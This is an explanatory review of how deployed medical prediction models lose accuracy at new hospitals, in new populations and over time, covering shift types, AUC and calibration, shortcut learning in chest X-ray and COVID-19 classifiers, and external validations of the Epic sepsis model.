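# How much accuracy deployed models lose at new sites, in new populations and over time

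## How a drop in performance is measured

A predictive model is a program that uses known facts about a case, such as a chest X-ray or blood results, to estimate something not yet known, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. Developers fit the model to past cases with known answers, then check it on cases they held back. In use, the model receives data from other people, other machines and later years, and its predictions often get worse. Researchers call any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use a distribution shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites documented losses of this kind in health care, loan approval, wildlife conservation and education.

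*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines two terms used in medicine. Internal validation is a test on data from the population that supplied the training data, and external validation is a test on people from a different location, period or setting. Machine-learning researchers make much the same distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution test data.

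Researchers can externally validate a model without a live system, and very often do so retrospectively, by running it on stored records with known outcomes. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out a practical reason for this in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. Cases in live use arrive without confirmed answers, so a hospital may be unable to tell how well its model is doing.

### Three ways the data can change

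A shift can change the inputs to a model (X), how often the outcome it predicts (Y) occurs, or the relation between X and Y.

Castro and colleagues describe a model trained to outline brain tumours using research scans, mostly of older patients, from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI machine. A hospital then uses the model with ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners. The hospital's images differ in quality from the research scans, and younger patients' brains differ in size and appearance. Statisticians call a change in the inputs, P(X), covariate shift if the probability of the outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same.

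An outcome can be more common in one setting than in another. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) gives the example of patients with chest pain. Heart attacks make up a different share of these patients in general practice than among those referred to an acute cardiac centre, even if a heart attack looks the same in both places. This is label shift, or prevalence shift, in which P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. Label shift can also happen within one hospital. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasons, public health measures and demographic change among the causes, and notes that several remedies do not require full retraining.

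Concept shift, a change in the relation between the input and the correct answer, is harder to repair. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy haze on chest X-rays that radiologists might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) notes that new treatment protocols can also cause concept shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks it as the most severe form of shift because the rule the model learned no longer holds.

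Real shifts usually combine these types. In the scanner example, the younger patients also have different types of tumour, so the frequencies change along with the images. A change in frequency also alters P(Y|X) by itself. For example, the same chest pain is more likely to indicate a heart attack where heart attacks are common. The term "changed relation" is therefore best kept for changes that a new base rate cannot explain. As Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) remark in *Why did the Model Fail?*, many shifts have no effect on a given model, and some improve its score.

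### What the scores measure

Most of the models covered here output a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold at which that number triggers an alert. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Van Calster and colleagues use ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It had an AUC of 0.91 on 894 women whose data were not used to develop it. This means that a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour would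 get a higher score than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one about nine times in ten.

The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though women at extremely high risk would then appear to be safe. The AUC does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 10% risk, about one in ten has the condition.

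Clinicians who receive alerts tend to care about something else again, namely how many of the alerts are right. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends heavily on prevalence, the share of people in the group who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90, and two hospitals each run it on 1,000 patients.

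| | Prevalence 7% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 70 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (60% of them) | 42 | 12 |
| Patients without the condition | 930 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 93 | 98 |
| All alerts | 135 | 110 |
| PPV | 31% | 11% |

Nearly one alert in three is right at the first hospital, compared with about one in nine at the second. The same model separates the sick from the well no worse at the second hospital, but there are fewer sick people to find there and slightly more healthy people to flag by mistake. A low PPV at a new site is therefore weak evidence on its own that a model has failed there.

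Calibration does get worse in this example. If the first hospital had tuned the model so that an alert meant a 31% risk, the second would tell its patients their risk was 31% when it was actually 11%. Correcting the base rate would fix this error.

Van Amsterdam generalises the point into a rule about which score to expect to change. A diagnostic model predicts a cause, such as a heart attack, from its effects, such as chest pain. Where heart attacks are rarer, those that occur should still look the same, so the AUC stays the same and calibration worsens. A prognostic model predicts a later effect, such as a heart attack, from its causes, such as age and cholesterol. In a clinic with a different range of patients, the risk at a given age and cholesterol level should be the same, so calibration stays the same and the AUC changes.

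He tested half of this on published validations of cardiovascular models, but had no calibration data to test the other half. The variance of relative changes in AUC was roughly eight times as high for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This is consistent with his argument, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations concerned diagnostic models. He also concedes that real diagnostic models mix causes and effects, and that reviews do find sensitivity and specificity varying with prevalence, so the arithmetic in the table describes an idealized case.

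### When the new patients are harder to tell apart

The AUC can fall because of a change in case mix, the blend of easy and hard, sick and healthy cases in a test population, even if every risk the model gives is accurate. Almost any model of the risk of death will rank patients well on a ward that holds both young people with broken wrists and old people in organ failure. It will rank them less well on a ward that holds only old people in organ failure. Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) point out in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* that in the extreme case, where all the patients are identical on the model's inputs, a perfectly valid model would have an AUC of 0.5.

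Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, used a simulation with a single predictor to measure how AUC changes when new patients are more alike. They kept the relation between predictor and outcome the same but cut the spread of the predictor by a quarter. The median AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88.

They also tested roughly the reverse case. The predictor's effect was a third weaker in the new population, so this time the model's coefficients were wrong, but the patients varied more. The AUC stayed at 0.92, when correct coefficients would have given 0.96. The AUC can therefore stay the same when a model has deteriorated, and it can also fall by more than the deterioration explains.

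Researchers who have individual patients' records can separate the effect of case mix on the AUC from the model's own error. They assume that the model's predicted risks for the new patients are exactly right, generate outcomes at random from those risks, and compute the AUC on these simulated outcomes. The result is the AUC that a valid model would get on this group. The gap between the original AUC and this benchmark is due to case mix, and the remaining gap between the benchmark and the observed AUC is due to the model's own error.

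Gulati and colleagues tested cardiovascular models on patients from clinical trials, whose entry rules tend to make participants alike. The median AUC dropped from 0.76 to 0.64. They attributed about half of the loss to the narrower case mix, which makes patients harder to tell apart by risk, rather than to failure of the models. Published AUCs alone are not enough to separate these two causes.

Cai and colleagues offer a related method that also works for accuracy, the share of correct answers. Their example is a model that predicts whether people are employed. It was trained in West Virginia, where it is right 70% of the time, and is right 61% of the time in Maryland. They train a second model to guess which state a record comes from. The records it cannot place with confidence represent the kind of person found in both states, and the researchers compare the employment model's errors on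 that shared group. They then divide the nine-point loss into three parts: one for a larger share of people who were already hard to predict in West Virginia, one for a changed relation between demographics and employment, and one for kinds of people the training data hardly covered. Reweighting the old data may deal with the familiar hard cases, whereas a changed relation may call for new labelled data or different inputs.

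### Choosing what to compare with

A drop in performance is measured against a baseline, usually the model's score on held-back data from its original source. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of benchmark datasets for shifts between training and deployment data, explains why that baseline can mislead. One of its tasks is to find wheat heads in photographs of fields, with training pictures from Europe and test pictures from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed heads are harder to pick out. If the North American fields were denser, a model trained on European fields would score lower there than in Europe, but so would a model trained only on North American fields. Comparing the European model's two scores would then attribute the whole difference to the shift, even though part of it came from the test pictures being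 harder.

The fairer comparison tests two models on the same North American photographs. One is trained only on European fields, and the other on a mixture that includes some fields from the test regions. The first model was 49.6% accurate and the second 63.3%. The gap of 13.7 percentage points is the part of the drop that training on fields from the new regions would have recovered.

This baseline requires enough labeled data from the new site for both training and testing, which few hospitals have. The mixed model also has to fit both regions at once, so it may do a little worse than a model trained only on the new region, in which case the measured loss is slightly too small. Koh and colleagues use the ordinary comparison where they expect old and new sites to be equally difficult, for instance with photographs from several hundred wildlife cameras split at random. Medical studies that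 compare internal with external validation also make the ordinary comparison, but they usually can't assume equal difficulty, because one or two new hospitals are not a random draw from hundreds.

### A rough common scale

Some studies report AUC and others accuracy, and a fall of ten points means more from a low start than from a high one. One simple remedy is to subtract what guessing would score and look at the rest, the margin over chance. For AUC the margin is AUC − 0.5. For accuracy on a two-way task with equal numbers of each answer it is accuracy − 50%. The relative loss is

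(old margin − new margin) / old margin

A drop in AUC can be measured as a share of the model's original margin over 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. A model that falls from 0.90 to 0.80 loses a quarter of its margin, which shrinks from 0.40 to 0.30. A model that falls from 0.70 to 0.60 loses half, though both AUCs fall by 0.10. Van Amsterdam and Gulati and colleagues use the same formula with the sign reversed, so a loss is negative.

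The share of a model's margin over guessing that is lost is a crude measure. It does not correct for case mix. The medians in Gulati and colleagues' study, 0.76 and 0.64, imply a loss of 46% of the margin, but half of that loss came from more uniform patients. The measure also treats AUC and accuracy as equivalent, although a badly placed threshold lowers accuracy without changing AUC. It also depends on choosing a sensible value for guessing. Where 95% of patients are healthy, a program that calls everyone healthy is 95% accurate, and subtracting 50 would give it a margin of 45 points even though it detects no disease. Despite these limits, the measure can distinguish a loss of a tenth of the margin from a loss of nine tenths.

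All the shifts described so far are natural shifts, meaning that nobody designed them to fool the model. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Because the attacker is looking for errors, the model can end up doing worse than guessing. If its accuracy drops from 80% to zero on a balanced two-way task, it has lost its whole 30-point margin over chance and fallen another 50 points. People cite both kinds of failure as evidence that predictive models are fragile. It is an open question what share of its margin a model usually loses at a new hospital, in a new group of patients or over a few years, and whether that share comes close to the loss an attacker can cause.

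## Pneumonia detection on chest X-rays from three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the best-known tests of a medical model at new hospitals. The retrospective test used 158,323 stored chest X-rays, and no doctor acted on the predictions.

The X-rays came from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers trained three versions of DenseNet-121, a standard image-recognition network pretrained on ordinary photographs: one on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both. They reserved a fifth of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients and all the Indiana X-rays for testing. This gave five comparisons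 between a model's score at the hospital systems it was trained on and its score at a new one. The table also gives each loss as a share of the margin over chance.

| Trained at | New site | AUC at home | AUC at new site | Share of margin lost | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.750 | 0.695 | 22% | Yes |
| NIH | Indiana | 0.750 | 0.725 | 10% | No |
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.802 | 0.717 | 28% | Yes |
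| Mount Sinai | Indiana | 0.802 | 0.756 | 15% | No |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | Indiana | 0.931 | 0.815 | 27% | Yes |

The AUC was lower at the new site in all five comparisons, and three of the drops were statistically significant. Every model's AUC still stayed well above 0.5, the value expected from random guessing.

### How recognising the hospital raised the score

The jointly trained model had a much higher AUC (0.931) than the single-hospital models on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but its test set mixed X-rays from both hospitals. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone, almost the same as the single-hospital models.

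A model can do better on the mixed test set than on either hospital's X-rays alone because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai. Zech and colleagues found it in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. At those rates, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the mixed set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH.

Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. It got an AUC of 0.861 on their test set. AUC is based on random pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. In about 73% of these pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In about 25%, both are from the same hospital, and the rule is right half the time. It is wrong in the remaining 2%. Together, these give an AUC of about 0.86.

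A network can use this rule only if it can tell from an X-ray where it was taken. The researchers trained a separate network to do that, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. One clue was the small metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 squares, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

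A network also sorted all 6,254 of Mount Sinai's test X-rays correctly into inpatient wards and the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model used at only one hospital can predict pneumonia better by recognising the machine.

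The token and the reversed colours are shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but have no stable link to the disease. Shortcut learning is a model's tendency to rely on such features.

### Changing the prevalence on purpose

A hospital can be recognisable from its X-rays without the pneumonia model using that information. To test whether the model did use it, Zech and colleagues built five training groups, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every group, pneumonia affected 5% of patients, and men and women equally. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

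| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. As the difference in rates grew, its score at the training hospitals rose, but its score in Indiana did not.

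The Indiana scores also fell as the imbalance grew, which suggests that the model learned the hospital shortcut in place of some features of the disease. This is less certain, because the 95% intervals for the highest and lowest Indiana scores overlap (0.645–0.819 and 0.552–0.730). The experiment is much stronger evidence that shortcuts inflate scores at the training hospitals than that they lower scores elsewhere.

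Most of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 probably came from an inflated starting score. The jointly trained model had the highest Indiana score of the three models, even though all the Indiana X-rays came from one system, so telling NIH from Mount Sinai could not help it there. Its 0.815 is also no lower than the 0.805 and 0.733 it scored within each training hospital.

### Other explanations for the drops

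The hospital shortcut cannot explain the other two significant drops, because those models were trained on X-rays from a single hospital. Some other difference between NIH and Mount Sinai must have caused them, and there are several possibilities.

One difference between the hospital systems is how their data defined "pneumonia". At NIH, a rule-based program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. For Mount Sinai, the researchers trained their own program on 405 hand-labelled reports, and it counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. In Indiana, human curators read the reports. A model trained on one definition and tested on another will lose some accuracy even if it reads the images equally well.

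The patients differed too. Most Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Zech and colleagues say they could not fully separate these influences.

Indiana is also a weak test because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. The interval for the NIH-trained model there runs from 0.644 to 0.807, so the model could have lost about 40% of its margin or improved. The two non-significant results are therefore poor evidence that the models transferred well.

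The researchers set each threshold to catch at least 95% of cases. At that setting, 48% of the Mount Sinai model's alerts were right at Mount Sinai, compared with about 1% in Indiana. Specificity fell from 43% to 9%, but the low prevalence of pneumonia in Indiana caused most of the drop. Even if specificity had not changed, fewer than 2% of the Indiana alerts would have been right.

### COVID-19 detectors built from mismatched sources

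In 2020, many developers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so they took positive images from one source and negative images from another. The diagnosis could therefore be predicted perfectly from the source, whereas in the pneumonia data it could be predicted only partly. Joseph Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in an account of his team's work by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

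DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated this kind of detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Their Dataset I combined 408 positive X-rays, taken from websites and figures in scientific papers, with the 112,120 NIH X-rays as negatives. Dataset II was meant to be fairer because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain, but its 1,596 X-rays from COVID-19 patients came from several hospitals, while its 96,270 negatives came from one hospital in an earlier collection.

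Each dataset then served as the external test for models trained on the other. DeGrave and colleagues report AUCs averaged over repeated training runs. Models trained on Dataset I fell from 0.992 to 0.76, a loss of 47% of their margin over chance. Models trained on Dataset II, which was collected in a single region, still fell from 0.995 to 0.70, a loss of 60%.

The researchers checked some less worrying explanations for the gap. Simpler models lost just as much accuracy, so the size of the network was not the cause. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some X-rays labeled positive might have shown no visible disease. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

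These were retrospective tests of rebuilt models. Alex DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such detectors was probably "rare or nonexistent". At least one, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

### How researchers find shortcuts

A drop in accuracy at a new hospital is a sign of shortcut learning, but it does not show which features the model used as shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues looked for those features in three ways.

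They began with saliency maps, which colour an X-ray according to how much each pixel affects the prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the corners of the image and the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to diagnose COVID-19.

Next they trained generative networks to redraw negative X-rays to look positive and positive ones to look negative. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of disease, but they also changed the markers and the image borders. The COVID-19 detectors reliably reversed their predictions on the redrawn images.

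In the most direct test, the researchers edited the X-rays. In one example, they swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from about one in a million to about even. Fewer than 1% of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The positive X-ray's odds fell after the swap but stayed at about 80 to 1, so the model did not rely on the marker alone.

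External validation can miss a shortcut that exists at both the training hospital and the new one. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and whether the beam had passed from front to back, in X-rays from new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, it will raise the external score too. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease. They measured the half that was lost at new hospitals, but did not estimate how much of the rest came from shortcuts.

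Chest drains are another shortcut that could still work at a new hospital. Doctors use them to treat a collapsed lung, so they often appear in X-rays labelled with that condition. Zech and colleagues warn that a model relying on drains might miss an untreated patient in an emergency department, who still needs the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) searches for such shortcuts in MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, by fitting simple classifiers to the signals in its successive layers.

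Researchers can also check the data before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether a single property, such as sharpness or contrast, is enough to separate positive from negative X-rays. Either property was enough in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues had taken their positive images from one of those three, the Valencian project BIMCV, and their negatives from elsewhere, which may explain why they had trouble with Spanish data although these tests found neither shortcut in BIMCV. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers free software that flags suspect images for human review.

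Better data seem to matter more than a better network. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that across the hundreds of models his team audited, changing the architecture had little effect but changing the data had a large effect. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases.

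Saliency maps are less useful for checking an individual patient's result. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether a model is more likely to be right when its map concentrates on the chest. They trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Maps for wrong alerts were usually as plausible as maps for correct ones. Adding the maps to a check based on the model's confidence improved the AUC for spotting errors by at most 0.011. For one network, the relation between map concentration and correctness reversed, so a check tuned at NIH worked worse in Hanoi. Confidence alone was a better but still modest guide, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.69 for spotting false alerts.

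### Recent studies of site recognition and external accuracy

Networks can identify the source of a chest X-ray even after researchers remove the obvious clues. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) used four large public collections: NIH, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and PadChest from Spain. They cropped the images to the lungs and blacked out the top corners, where markers usually appear. Their best network still identified the correct collection 99.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

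The model for identifying an X-ray's source scored 99.0% on images that contained only the lungs, the heart and nearby structures, and 93.7% on images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Cutting the images into patches and shuffling them made little difference (97.8%). Shuffling every pixel, which leaves only the overall mix of light and dark, reduced the score to 62.5%. Dack and Dai conclude that texture and brightness identify the source more than anatomy does. Large models pretrained on tissue slides also pick up features that identify the hospital.

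These results show that the information is present, but they don't establish whether a diagnostic model uses it. Studies of external accuracy report widely different losses.

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of the same four collections and tested them on the other three. Averaged over all their results, the AUC fell from 0.88 at home to 0.63 elsewhere, a loss of about two thirds of the margin. Chapagai and colleagues found far smaller changes for their two networks:

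| Network trained on NIH X-rays | New site | AUC at NIH, same findings | AUC at new site | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Stanford | 0.857 | 0.824 | −9% |
| Vision transformer | Stanford | 0.844 | 0.803 | −12% |
| DenseNet-121 | Hanoi | 0.829 | 0.893 | +19% |
| Vision transformer | Hanoi | 0.817 | 0.886 | +22% |

Chapagai and colleagues suggest that the scores rose in Hanoi because the labels there were better. Panels of five radiologists had labelled the Hanoi X-rays, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from reports. Radiologists had also labelled the Stanford test images, so the losses measured there may be underestimates.

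The two studies are hard to reconcile. Rafferty and Rajan's NIH-trained networks averaged 0.51 on Stanford X-rays, which is close to chance. The studies used different Stanford images, labels and lists of findings, and those choices, or the training itself, probably explain more of the gap than the hospital does. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network only once, and some of their results look unstable. Of two closely related networks trained on the Boston X-rays, one scored 0.860 in Spain and the other 0.485. That difference also fits poorly with their conclusion that the choice of datasets matters more than the choice of network.

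An earlier study had relatively encouraging results. *CheXternal: Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Chest X-ray* (2021) compared eight models with radiologists on an external set of X-rays. None did significantly worse than the radiologists, and five did significantly better.

Both recent studies found that alert thresholds transfer badly. Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet caught 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH and under 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford patients well, with an AUC of 0.83. Rafferty and Rajan mostly saw the opposite failure, with models that flagged nearly everyone. A hospital could correct much of the first problem by resetting the threshold on a sample of its own labelled X-rays, but this would not fix a model that ranks patients at random.

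A good score at the site where a model was developed can also depend on which patients are in the test set. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used what was known about each patient before the X-ray to estimate how likely each diagnosis was. When they matched or reweighted patients so that this earlier information no longer predicted the label, the models did worse.

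A model can also lose accuracy without moving to a new hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays from a single institution, collected over different but overlapping periods. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, a loss of about a third of the model's margin above chance (0.5).

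## The Epic sepsis model in United States hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Prompt treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise early, so many American hospitals use software that checks patients' records for early signs. The best-documented product comes from Epic Systems. More than half of US hospitals and health systems used the company's electronic health records in 2021. Hundreds of hospitals used its sepsis model in patient care before outside researchers had adequately evaluated it.

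Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each fact about a patient by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. Epic developed it on 405,000 encounters (visits or hospital stays), according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Healthcare IT News). The inputs include demographic details, laboratory results and medication orders. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021).

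### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, retrospectively examined version 1 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, which had not supplied any of the development data. They compared the model's scores from 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019 with the patients' outcomes.

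Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations (7%). At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%), of which 843 involved sepsis, so its sensitivity was 33% and its PPV was 12%. Its AUC was 0.63, so it had apparently lost between half and three fifths of the margin over chance (an AUC of 0.5) that Epic had reported.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes. It said the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had ignored the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. A low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, whereas attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. But with a higher threshold, the model would have missed even more than the two thirds of cases it already missed, and its AUC would still have been 0.63.

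Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. These patients had not received antibiotics in time, so an alert might have helped them most. Finding them would have meant checking 6,971 flagged patients, or about 38 for each patient found.

### What counts as sepsis, and when it begins

Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The Michigan team counted patients who met the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveillance criteria, or who had a relevant diagnosis code along with signs of inflammation and organ damage within six hours of each other.

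Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic was not wrong in its analysis but that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. He objected to Epic's definition because billing practices vary between hospitals and clinicians miss some cases. A model developed on that definition is trained to predict when a clinician will recognise sepsis, not when a patient will develop it.

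Another hospital's results suggest that the definition of sepsis affected the model's measured accuracy. Cull and colleagues (2023) identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83 for version 1, at the top of Epic's range, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). The patients also differed, so this comparison alone cannot show how much of the gap came from the definition.

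### Why antibiotic orders flatter the model

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics, and the order raises the model's score at 10:15. At 11:00, laboratory results show organ damage and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A standard evaluation would credit the model with a warning 45 minutes before onset, even though the doctor had already ordered treatment. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

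Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect in 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020. They looked for orders suggesting that a clinician already suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and tests for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The researchers then scored version 1 on three progressively smaller sets of its predictions.

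| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The second row closely reproduces the 2021 result. The third row covers the period when a warning would have given clinicians new information, and during that period the model ranked patients no better than chance.

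Leakage was probably not the only reason for the drop. Kamran and colleagues also tested a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, almost to the 0.5 expected by chance. Prediction is harder for any model early in a stay, when less information is available. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, by 0.15 compared with 0.09, and the researchers suggest that this is because it relies on clinicians' decisions.

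The scoring method may have exaggerated the difference between the rows. It used the highest score from each hospitalization, so a patient with more scores had more chances of a high one. Patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours and the others for 86, which would raise the AUC in the first row. But patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of only five hours. The second row compares their highest score from those few hours with other patients' highest score from a whole stay, which would lower the AUC. This would also lower the AUC of the simple model, which was still within 0.02 of Epic's.

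### Hospitals with sicker patients

Version 1 also did better at some hospitals than others. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a 2023 letter by Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, who compared nine hospitals using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in people who are already very ill. These traits tend to occur together and the study covered only nine hospitals, so it cannot show which trait matters most.

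Harris Health, a public hospital system in Houston, began using version 1 in December 2022. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) retrospectively reviewed all 145,885 adult encounters at Harris Health's two emergency departments in 2023. The model was in live use, and doctors and nurses saw a pop-up alert when they opened the chart of a patient who had scored at least 6.

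When Ostermayer and colleagues required sepsis to follow within six hours of an alert, the model's sensitivity was 15% and its PPV was 8%. When they counted sepsis at any point in the hospital stay, the same alerts had a sensitivity of 41% and a PPV of 31%. But half of the alerts that were correct by the second count appeared after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

The researchers think the patient population contributed to the poor result. Most of the patients were Hispanic (59%) or Black (26%), and many had low incomes, so they probably differed from the people in Epic's development data. However, the researchers did not compare the model's accuracy between these groups or report an AUC. Late alerts are at least as plausible an explanation, and they would be a problem with any group of patients.

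Studies have found mixed results on whether the alerts help patients. Burgin and colleagues (cited by Kamran and colleagues) found that patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics sooner when a hospital used version 1. Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after their hospital introduced alerts. Dutta and colleagues warn that this before-and-after comparison relied on billing codes, and that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases.

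### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of the model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones. Epic trained it using Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis that requires suspected infection and a marked worsening of organ function. Hospitals can also tune the model on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

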